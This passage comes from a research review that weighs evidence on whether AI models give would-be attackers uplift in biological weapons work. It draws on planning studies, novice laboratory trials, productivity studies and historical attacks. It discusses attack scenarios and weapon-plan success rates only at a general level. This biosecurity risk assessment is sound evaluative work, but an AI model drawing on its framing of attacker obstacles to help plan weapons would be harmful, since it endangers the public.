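The chances of success describe only plans written with AI, so they don't measure uplift. Gupta and colleagues based the thresholds mainly on how often past plots had succeeded. Attackers used the weapon in 23 of 89 biological plots but only 3 of 42 radiological ones, so the threshold for delivery was 26% for biological plans and 7% for radiological ones. The biological plans would have reached the radiological threshold for delivery and exceeded the one for mass casualties.

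The table also uses the lower of two averages, one from the scientific graders and one from the security specialists. The security specialists gave the chemical, biological and radiological plans similar chances of delivering the weapon, between 23% and 25%. The scientists gave the radiological plans 23% and the biological plans 7%. Biology therefore looked less promising mainly because the scientists thought the technical work would fail, which fits the argument that laboratory skill is the main obstacle.

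### How far to trust the low result for biology

The Amazon study is the best evidence so far on whether AI helps biological misuse more than other misuse, and it suggests that AI does not. But the study tested only one model and one scenario per weapon. AI might have helped more with a biological plan built around a different agent, and less with a different radiological plan. The nuclear scenario hardly tests weapon-making, because its main problem is smuggling.

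Gupta and colleagues also didn't test whether the uplift was significantly larger in one domain than in another. They checked each domain against the rule separately, so one could narrowly pass and another narrowly fail even if AI helped both by nearly the same amount.

The required improvement of a tenth of the scale was especially hard to reach in biology. For the chance of mass casualties, it meant ten percentage points. Scientific graders gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average chance of only 2.6%, so AI could not have raised the average by ten points. Even a rise from 0.5% to 2.6%, a risk ratio of about five, would not have counted as material uplift on that measure. The biological plans could still have met the requirement on other measures, such as accuracy, where it was about one point on an 11-point scale.

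The correction for multiple measures makes moderate gains even harder to detect. Graders scored the biological plans on up to 29 measures. If the correction covered all of them, a comparison of 49 people with AI and 90 without could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Without the correction, the figure would be about 0.5. The correction reduces false alarms, but a result that isn't significant under it isn't evidence of no uplift.

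Refusals might also have affected the comparison, but Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the model refused requests in each domain. Developers often put stricter safeguards on biology than on other subjects. If Amazon had already trained its model to be more cautious about biology, that could explain part of the low uplift.

No group revised its plans without AI, and this flaw tends to exaggerate uplift. The crossover group's improvement includes whatever people would have gained from four more hours and a second look, which makes the revision half of the rule easier to meet. For the other half, the trial compared people who planned from scratch under the same conditions, and the radiological plans met that half too.

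Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the scores are experts' predictions. Participants had only six hours to write a first plan, whereas an attacker might have months. A model that writes quickly could therefore make a plan more complete while giving its author only what they could have found with more time. The graders were told not to penalise short notes, but they marked plans down for missing steps.

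Amazon published the radiological result even though it had an interest in finding its model safe. Amazon says it changed the model's training and filters until the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds in a retest. Outsiders can't easily check this because the paper doesn't name the model.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 provide some independent support for the ranking. Anthropic reports that its chemical experts rated the model's uplift higher than the typical biological expert did. The panels were small and judged different tasks, but they used another company's model, and their ratings also did not put biology first.

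Neither company's comparison included a matched benign task, so neither settles whether AI helps more with harmful biology than with harmless biology. The comparisons also don't contradict the claim that biology is special because of the harm at stake. Amazon's biological scenario involved infecting at least 100 people at a public event, not starting a pandemic.

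## Trials in a working laboratory

The scientists who graded Amazon's biological plans thought the technical work would probably fail. To find out whether an LLM helps with that work, researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory and see what they produce. Few teams have tried this, and most of the evidence comes from a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and the 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues.

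### A pilot with ten people

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never done hands-on biology. Each tried to make harmless bacteria produce the precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

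On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed all three days, compared with one of the five internet users. After a second attempt, four AI users and three internet users had done so, and the risk ratio fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Two of these seven people had made no detectable protein, which left three real successes with AI and two without. Even the gap on the first attempt could easily be luck, because a gap at least that large in AI's favour would appear about one time in four if AI made no difference.

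Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt. This made the task easier for everyone and may have hidden some of AI's effect.

The researchers learned more from watching people work. Early volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and kept getting instructions to press red buttons that their equipment didn't have. Written answers from o1 seemed to solve that problem, but some users found that the length of the answers slowed their work. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on recording how people use a model instead of testing for statistical significance. Researchers can use such records to explain why AI helps or fails, but not to measure how much it helps, which decisions about safeguards depend on.

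### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the larger trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had studied biological subjects. Many of these novices therefore knew more biology than the average member of the public.

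Participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They had five tasks:

- Pipetting: measuring very small amounts of liquid accurately, as a warm-up.
- Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
- Molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA.
- Virus production: making a harmless virus that can't multiply by itself.
- RNA quantification: measuring the amount of a particular genetic molecule in a sample.

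The "core sequence" of cell culture, cloning and virus production stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so completing all three produced nothing dangerous.

The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Everyone had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The AI group could switch between leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests. The internet group had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, with AI tools blocked. Neither group could use email or messaging to ask an expert for help.

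The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. After the trial, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original target, which was unrealistic with the supplies they had provided. They made the change before anyone analysing the results knew which participants were in which group, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either side.

### What nine successes can show

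Only nine people completed the core sequence, and AI users were slightly less likely to do so.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |

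The 95% confidence interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. So few people succeeded that if two more AI users had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result, a success rate about 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which means a rise to about 17.5%.

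The result does rule out the very large gain that many people expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts of the outcome by 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 12% of internet users and 27% of AI users would complete the core sequence, a gain of 15 percentage points. The largest gain compatible with the results is about seven points.

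The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about how much AI would multiply the chance of success. They predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval.

The low success rate is reassuring in itself. Even if AI multiplied the internet group's rate by 2.62, only about 17% of novices would complete the sequence in eight weeks, in a laboratory someone else had equipped. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for METR that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results. He also values the trial for establishing how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about.

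### More progress, but few more finishers

AI users did better at four of the five separate tasks. The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, because more people succeeded at it than at the later tasks. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but it came from a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that AI made people do worse, would have given weaker evidence.

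The difference was larger and statistically significant among the 128 people with good attendance. In this group, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. However, this comparison leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. If AI affected who stayed, the two groups may no longer be alike. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons.

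AI users succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, but more than half of the internet group learned it too. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher because it requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The internet group's success supports the argument by Jia and colleagues that inexperience in a laboratory is a weak barrier. It also means that AI did not remove the barrier for most of those who succeeded.

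To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. Each step except the last one in molecular cloning was reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group. Active Site's own summary of the trial gives the result as 16 of 17 steps, rather than 21 of 22.

That is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons would be, because nobody can reach a late step without completing the earlier ones. A group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead even if AI gives no further help. The researchers also modelled how far each person got in each task, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

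Such progress would matter if AI users needed only a few more weeks to finish. It would matter less if AI helped them get faster to a problem that it couldn't help them solve. An eight-week trial can't show which is true, but a longer one could.

### What the pooled estimate adds

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. It works roughly as follows:

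1. The model allows for some people being more skilled than others across the board.
2. It assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related but not identical.
3. It uses the tasks with many successes, such as cell culture, to improve its estimates for the tasks with few.
4. It predicts how AI would affect a similar task that was not part of the trial.

For such a task, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). There is also an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all, which leaves about a one-in-seven chance that it makes no difference or hinders the work.

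The model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. AI users didn't complete the sequence more often, so the higher figure comes mainly from their better results on separate tasks. The estimate is reasonable if AI helps with the different tasks in similar ways. It could be misleading if AI is useful for cell culture but poor at cloning, and there are hints of this in the raw results. Hong and colleagues also tried other versions of the model, which gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. They did all of this analysis after the trial, so the 1.42 estimate is better treated as a prediction to test in the next trial than as a finding equal to the main result.

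The estimate is a partial check on Amodei's suggestion that LLMs of the time might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. For novices doing laboratory work, a doubling is possible but higher than the best estimate, and a tripling is unlikely.

There is also little sign that small gains at each step multiplied across the sequence. If AI had raised the chance of success 1.42-fold at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would have risen 2.9-fold. The model's estimate is less than half that. One reason may be that AI did not improve users' success at cloning.

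### Wrong advice as well as clumsy hands

Many people took the main result as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Some of what participants reported fits that explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

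AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though about 40% never uploaded an image for the models to examine. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at molecular cloning, the one task at which the AI group did worse. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. A person can do this part entirely on a computer, so a good LLM should help most here.

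| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Hong and colleagues originally counted 56 of the 60 as asking for the right materials. But many of those 56 asked for several pieces of DNA, only some correct, and then used the wrong ones, according to their notebooks. On the original count, only 12 of 56 people (21%) with the right materials succeeded, which suggested that beginners lacked the practical skill. On the new count, 12 of 29 people (41%) with a workable plan succeeded.

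Forty-eight people asked for materials and failed. Of these, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked however skilled they were, and 17 had a workable plan but failed at the bench. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore one barrier, and unworkable plans were another.

The 41% may overstate how easy the practical work was. People who chose the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might have done worse even with correct advice. The count also doesn't show that AI's mistakes cancelled out a benefit. Internet users had to solve the same problem, and their notebooks would need the same check to establish how often they chose a bad plan. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original way of counting.

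### What newer models might change

Developers can improve a model's advice, but better models would help little if poor hand skills had caused most of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written prompts better. They think trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

To estimate roughly how much that might matter for cloning, suppose a newer model had given all 60 people who asked for materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12. The group's success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group, a risk ratio of about 1.8. More than half of the people with a workable plan would still have failed. The calculation is generous to AI because it assumes that those who chose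 badly were as good at practical work as those who chose well.

As of November 2026, no team appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The best evidence on novices doing hands-on work therefore comes from models more than a year old. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. Until someone does, the evidence that newer models help novices more in practice is indirect, because it comes from the models' better answers rather than novices' laboratory results.

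Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. Models with tools for biology might avoid the errors that made cloning harder, and people may become better at using AI. Righetti adds that other companies can take months to build useful products on a new model, so a trial that starts soon after release may miss some of the model's eventual benefit.

Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the machines that perform them. A person who requests an experiment doesn't need to know how to do it by hand. But people built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved DNA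 and related molecules, not living cells, and Turner points out that they didn't measure how much such a system would help a novice. An attacker would also need access to the laboratory, and its operators could refuse the request.

### Are novices the right people to test?

If Filippa Lentzos is right that AI mainly strengthens people who are already capable, a trial with novices may miss the greater danger. Hong and colleagues give one reason to take this objection seriously, which is that a trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and knows what to ask next, while a beginner may follow wrong advice for weeks. An experienced molecular biologist might have noticed many of the planning mistakes in the cloning task.

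Trained people are also more likely to succeed without AI, so a smaller relative improvement can produce more additional successes. In an invented example, AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a difficult project from 0.1% to 0.2% and raises a trained team's chance from 10% to 15%. The novice's risk ratio is higher, at 2.0 compared with 1.5, but AI adds one success per thousand attempts by novices and fifty per thousand by trained teams. Novices would have to make fifty times as many attempts as trained teams for AI to add the same number of successes in both groups.

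They might do so. People without scientific training vastly outnumber trained biologists, and Amodei's argument relies on the idea that those with the skill rarely want to kill on a large scale. The objection therefore depends partly on who attempts attacks, which can't be learned from a laboratory trial.

It is also uncertain whether trained people would gain more. Someone who can already do cell culture has little to learn about it from a chatbot, so AI would have to help with something harder. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 suggested changes that made one cloning procedure 79 times as efficient, but it did not compare trained people working with and without AI.

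Hong and colleagues found no clear sign in their trial that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on cell culture work. This result provides very little evidence about experts, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques.

No comparable laboratory trial with trained people exists. Righetti argues that researchers should begin piloting such trials now, even though it is hard to recruit expert teams and define success. The trials would also need stricter oversight, because a task closer to what a skilled attacker might attempt is more likely to produce dangerous knowledge. Active Site suggests extending its method to people such as PhD students, who would be easier to recruit than senior scientists and could be tested on more demanding but still harmless work.

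### The tasks were ordinary biology

Vaccine makers also grow cells and join pieces of DNA, and the Los Alamos volunteers made an insulin precursor, which is a step towards a medicine. Like other trials with harmless proxies, these two measure general help with biology and do not test for disproportionate uplift.

Differences between the tasks can't replace a matched comparison. AI's risk ratio was 1.54 for virus production, the task that sounds closest to misuse, and 0.85 for cloning. But only 23 people succeeded at virus production, and the uncertainty around its ratio ranges from about 0.7 to 3.3. The tasks also differed in difficulty and time allowed. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so if AI helped with cell culture, that could also raise the number who completed virus production. Even a reliable difference would show only that AI helps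 more with one ordinary technique than with another.

For safety and practicality, Hong and colleagues left out some of the work that distinguishes a weapons project from a legitimate one. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into a single project. Neither trial tested whether AI helps an attacker with that work more than it helps a legitimate scientist.

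## How much AI helps in ordinary work and legitimate biology

The laboratory trials did not include a comparable harmless task, so it is hard to say whether the effect they measured is large or small compared with AI's effect on other work. Studies of AI in offices, software companies and biology laboratories offer a rough comparison.

### Writing, analysis and customer service

AI saves a lot of time on short tasks that produce a document. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which people finished professional writing tasks about 40% faster with ChatGPT. In another trial, law students using GPT-4 took 22% less time to draft legal documents. Most of the ChatGPT users in the first experiment handed in its text with few or no changes, much as the novices tested by Zhang and colleagues seem to have passed on the models'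 answers.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or without AI. They earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7. AI raised their earnings about 2.5-fold, from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. Nearly half of the increase came from more people earning the bonus, although the average grade rose only from 3.3 to 3.9. A modest improvement in quality can therefore look large when the outcome depends on passing a threshold, as it does in many biological trials.

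The gain was much smaller on tasks that took several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI added $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but only $0.34 on these tasks, which was not statistically significant. Participants had only a basic chatbot, so newer systems that operate software themselves might do better. Merali also found that more powerful models produced better work on their own but didn't improve the work of people using them.

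*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen customer service agents an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but they did not solve more problems. Their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to return with the same problem within three days.

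The weakest customer service agents gained most, which fits Amodei's assumption that AI helps the unskilled most. The top fifth did worse with the assistant on both ratings and repeat contacts, apparently because it disrupted how they handled several chats at once. But customer service is very different from virology, and there were hints of the opposite pattern in OpenAI's 2024 biology trial.

### More code, but few more finished programs

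Software is the field where researchers can best follow AI's effect from first draft to finished product. Developers save their work in batches called *commits*, then submit a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to check the changes and add them to the shared program. Eventually they publish a version for users, called a *release*.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI. Average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their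 main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase in output.

Even this figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare each AI user only with people who hadn't yet started, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. In another analysis, they found a gain of about 1.5-fold after three months and twofold after nine. If practice explains that growth, an eight-week laboratory trial would miss much of the benefit. But better models also came out during those months, and the study couldn't separate their effect from that of practice.

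The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the extra requests didn't come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces. Human review didn't keep pace. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring about quality, but He and colleagues didn't measure how useful the added code was.

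Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards its users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from the same week one year earlier, before AI tools had spread as widely. The gains shrank at each later stage:

| Stage | Output with all the AI tools studied |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
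| Commits | 2.8× (up 180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× (up 30%) |

The contrast between commits and releases is slightly exaggerated. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that Demirer and colleagues didn't estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, because those tools can't publish software themselves. Without those tools, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. The researchers also found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but people's total use of them didn't.

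They explain the pattern with a *weak-link* model, in which a slow human stage holds back everything before it. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage. They estimate it at 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the formula is:

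output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose code and human effort both start at 1, so output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Multiplying the code by ten raises it only to 1.26, and adding even more code would barely increase it further. For output to rise much more, AI would have to help with the human stage too.

### When AI slowed developers down

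Estimates from one period can be a poor guide to the next. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial from early 2025 in which METR paid 16 experienced developers to work on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

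When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Future biological trials could have the same problem if they recruit scientists who rely on AI every day.

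The contrast with the gains that He and colleagues found may reflect the type of software as well as better models. In their study, AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. The newer collections also use more modern programming languages and tools, which could explain the difference. It's also possible that changing old code requires more tacit knowledge, held by the people who wrote it.

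People also tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew earlier self-reports had been too optimistic. The specialists who rated Claude's help with planning biological catastrophes were also reporting their own impressions, so their ratings warrant the same caution.

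### Persuasion

Persuasion is ordinary work that can also be misused, since fraudsters and propagandists depend on it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In written conversations about British policy, AI changed opinions more than laypeople, champion debaters or professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

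The experiment compared AI with human experts, rather than people using AI with people working without it, so this threefold advantage doesn't measure uplift. The result still counts against the idea that biology is where AI most clearly outdoes people. AI beat professionals at persuading strangers to give real money, whereas its clearest wins over experts in biology have come on written tests.

The advantage came largely from speed and volume. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Producing a lot of information quickly helps a chatbot in a text conversation, but not when someone is waiting for cells to grow.

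Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

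### AI in legitimate biology laboratories

The most relevant comparison would be a trial in which biologists attempted a legitimate project with and without AI. The two best-known demonstrations, both from OpenAI, instead tested what a model could achieve when professional laboratories carried out its ideas. The companies involved reported their own results.

In its December 2025 cloning work, OpenAI collaborated with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for joining and copying DNA. Scientists tested them, and the model used the results to plan further changes. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure from the same amount of DNA.

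That figure reflects two changes that improved the result 2.6-fold and 36-fold when tested separately, so one fairly simple change accounted for most of it. The team measured each proposal only once in the early rounds, and many of the most promising ones had smaller effects when retested, but it confirmed the final result in three independent experiments. It didn't give human scientists the same number of attempts, so nobody knows how much of the improvement they would have found without GPT-5.

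A 79-fold gain also doesn't make a project 79 times as fast. A scientist doing routine cloning usually needs only one correct copy, so the extra ones save little time. Greater efficiency matters more for building large collections of DNA variants, the use OpenAI emphasises. The company doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes.

The second demonstration removed people from much of the practical work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots performed them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures.

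The best mixture cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the previous record. SynBioBeta, a synthetic biology news site, reports that the cost fell from $698 to $422 a gram, so each dollar buys about 1.65 times as much protein. The result covers one protein and one production system, and people still had to handle ingredients and oversee changes to the procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

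It is also unclear how much GPT-5 contributed. A robotic laboratory that can test 36,000 mixtures might find a cheaper one with an ordinary search program, and other teams had already applied other kinds of machine learning to this problem. To isolate the language model's contribution, OpenAI and Ginkgo would have had to test another method with the same robots, budget and number of rounds.

Robots don't yet remove the practical obstacles either. In the cloning project, a robot reproduced most of the relative improvement from one of GPT-5's early suggestions, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as human scientists. OpenAI thinks more precise liquid handling and better temperature control would help.

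### The results side by side

The table lists these results alongside the biological ones. A ratio above 1 means a better result with AI, except in the persuasion study, where it means AI did better than human professionals.

| Study | Participants | Models | Compared with | Early or partial output | Finished or later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary work** | | | | | |
| Merali | Over 500 professionals | 13 models, up to 2025 | No AI | – | Earnings per minute on short tasks: 2.5× |
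| Ni and colleagues | Customer service agents | Early 2024 | No AI assistant | Faster chats, higher ratings | Repeat contacts: no significant change |
| METR's first trial | 16 experienced developers | Early 2025 | Same developers without AI | – | Speed on tasks: 0.84× |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers | 2025–2026 | Own earlier output, adjusted for trends | Pull requests: 1.46× | Not measured |
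| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 developers | 2022–2026 | Similar developers a year earlier | Commits: 2.8× | Releases: 1.3× |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2,888 potential donors | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Professional canvassers | Increase in immediate gift: 3.2× | New gift months later: no detectable difference |
| **Legitimate biology** | | | | | |
| OpenAI and Red Queen Bio | Professional scientists | GPT-5 (2025) | Standard procedure | Correct DNA copies: 79× | Not measured |
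| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Automated laboratory with staff | GPT-5 (2025–2026) | Previous lowest cost | Protein per dollar: 1.65× | Not measured |
| **Biological risk trials** | | | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 novices | Mostly mid-2025 | Internet only | Correct answers on pathogens: 4.0× | Not measured |
| Anthropic's 2025 trial | Small groups | Claude Opus 4 | Internet only | Marks for a written plan: 2.5× | Not tested |
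| Gupta and colleagues | People with some university science | Unreleased Amazon model | Search engine | Biological plans: no material uplift | Not tested |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Internet only | Cell culture: 1.25× | Three-task core sequence: 0.79× (0.24 to 2.62) |

In several settings, AI has large effects on answers, plans, code and conversations, but smaller effects on what eventually comes of them. The best evidence is from Demirer and colleagues, because they measured the early and late stages for the same developers. In biology, most of the contrast comes from comparing separate studies with different people and tasks. Hong and colleagues measured both stages in the same group, but too few people finished for a firm comparison.

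Merali's trial is an exception, because the professionals earned far more per minute on completed tasks, not just on first drafts. Many of their tasks ended with a document, so little work remained after the AI had written it. This suggests that AI helps less when slower human or physical work is needed to finish the job. Both laboratory work on weapons and making a vaccine require such work.

### Similar patterns can have different causes

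In software, the later stages seem to be slow because people have limited time to review and test code. In the cloning task, bad plans and failures in the lab held the novices back. A software developer can often run faulty code and see an error within seconds, while someone growing bacteria may wait days to learn that an experiment failed and may still not know why.

Some of the obstacles in ordinary work might not affect an attacker. A shortage of reviewers keeps limiting the output of a software company that publishes programs every month, but an attacker might need to succeed only once, and could wait. An attacker also doesn't have to persuade customers to download anything, which is the step where the last of the gains in software disappeared. But working in secret creates obstacles that a software company doesn't have. The studies of ordinary work don't measure any of these differences,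 so they can't show whether AI's gains shrink more or less in a weapons project than in a legitimate one.

### Why the ratios can't settle the claim

It is tempting to take a ratio from a biological trial and divide it by one from ordinary work, as in a four-group trial. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues built estimates that AI makes novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. Three choices of comparison give three different answers:

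| Ordinary work used for comparison | Ratio for that work | 1.42 divided by it | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software releases | 1.3 | 1.1 | AI helps both about equally |
| Code commits | 2.8 | 0.5 | AI helps ordinary work twice as much |
| METR's experienced developers | 0.84 | 1.7 | AI helps laboratory work much more |

None of these conclusions is sound. The laboratory figure measures the chance of success, while the others measure how much people produce or how fast they work. The comparisons also set undergraduates in an unfamiliar laboratory against professional software developers, and mix AI models from several years.

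Choosing similar people, models and measures would remove some of these problems, but the calculation would still compare one kind of harmless work with another.

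## Real attacks, observed misuse and the risk estimates built on them

Studies of harmless work leave out would-be attackers, who want to kill, have to hide what they are doing and must equip their own laboratories. Evidence about them comes from past attacks and, more recently, from AI companies' records of misuse and interviews with former terrorists. This evidence is scarce, so estimates of the risk depend heavily on judgement.

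### Two attacks before AI

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorists. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The cult tried several times to make biological agents and failed, possibly because it couldn't keep its equipment sterile. It then turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people according to Transformer, or 13 according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, and injured thousands.

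Even Aum's sarin attack did much less damage than the cult had intended. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult never worked out where and how to release the sarin. Aum's biological weapons work had failed at an earlier stage, in the laboratory.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. US investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax. If they were right, the attacker already had the skill that Aum failed to acquire.

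A modern chatbot might have helped Aum with its contaminated cultures and its planning, which fits Amodei's fear that AI will supply missing skill. It could have taught an anthrax specialist little about anthrax, but that case shows that skilled people sometimes have a motive to attack too.

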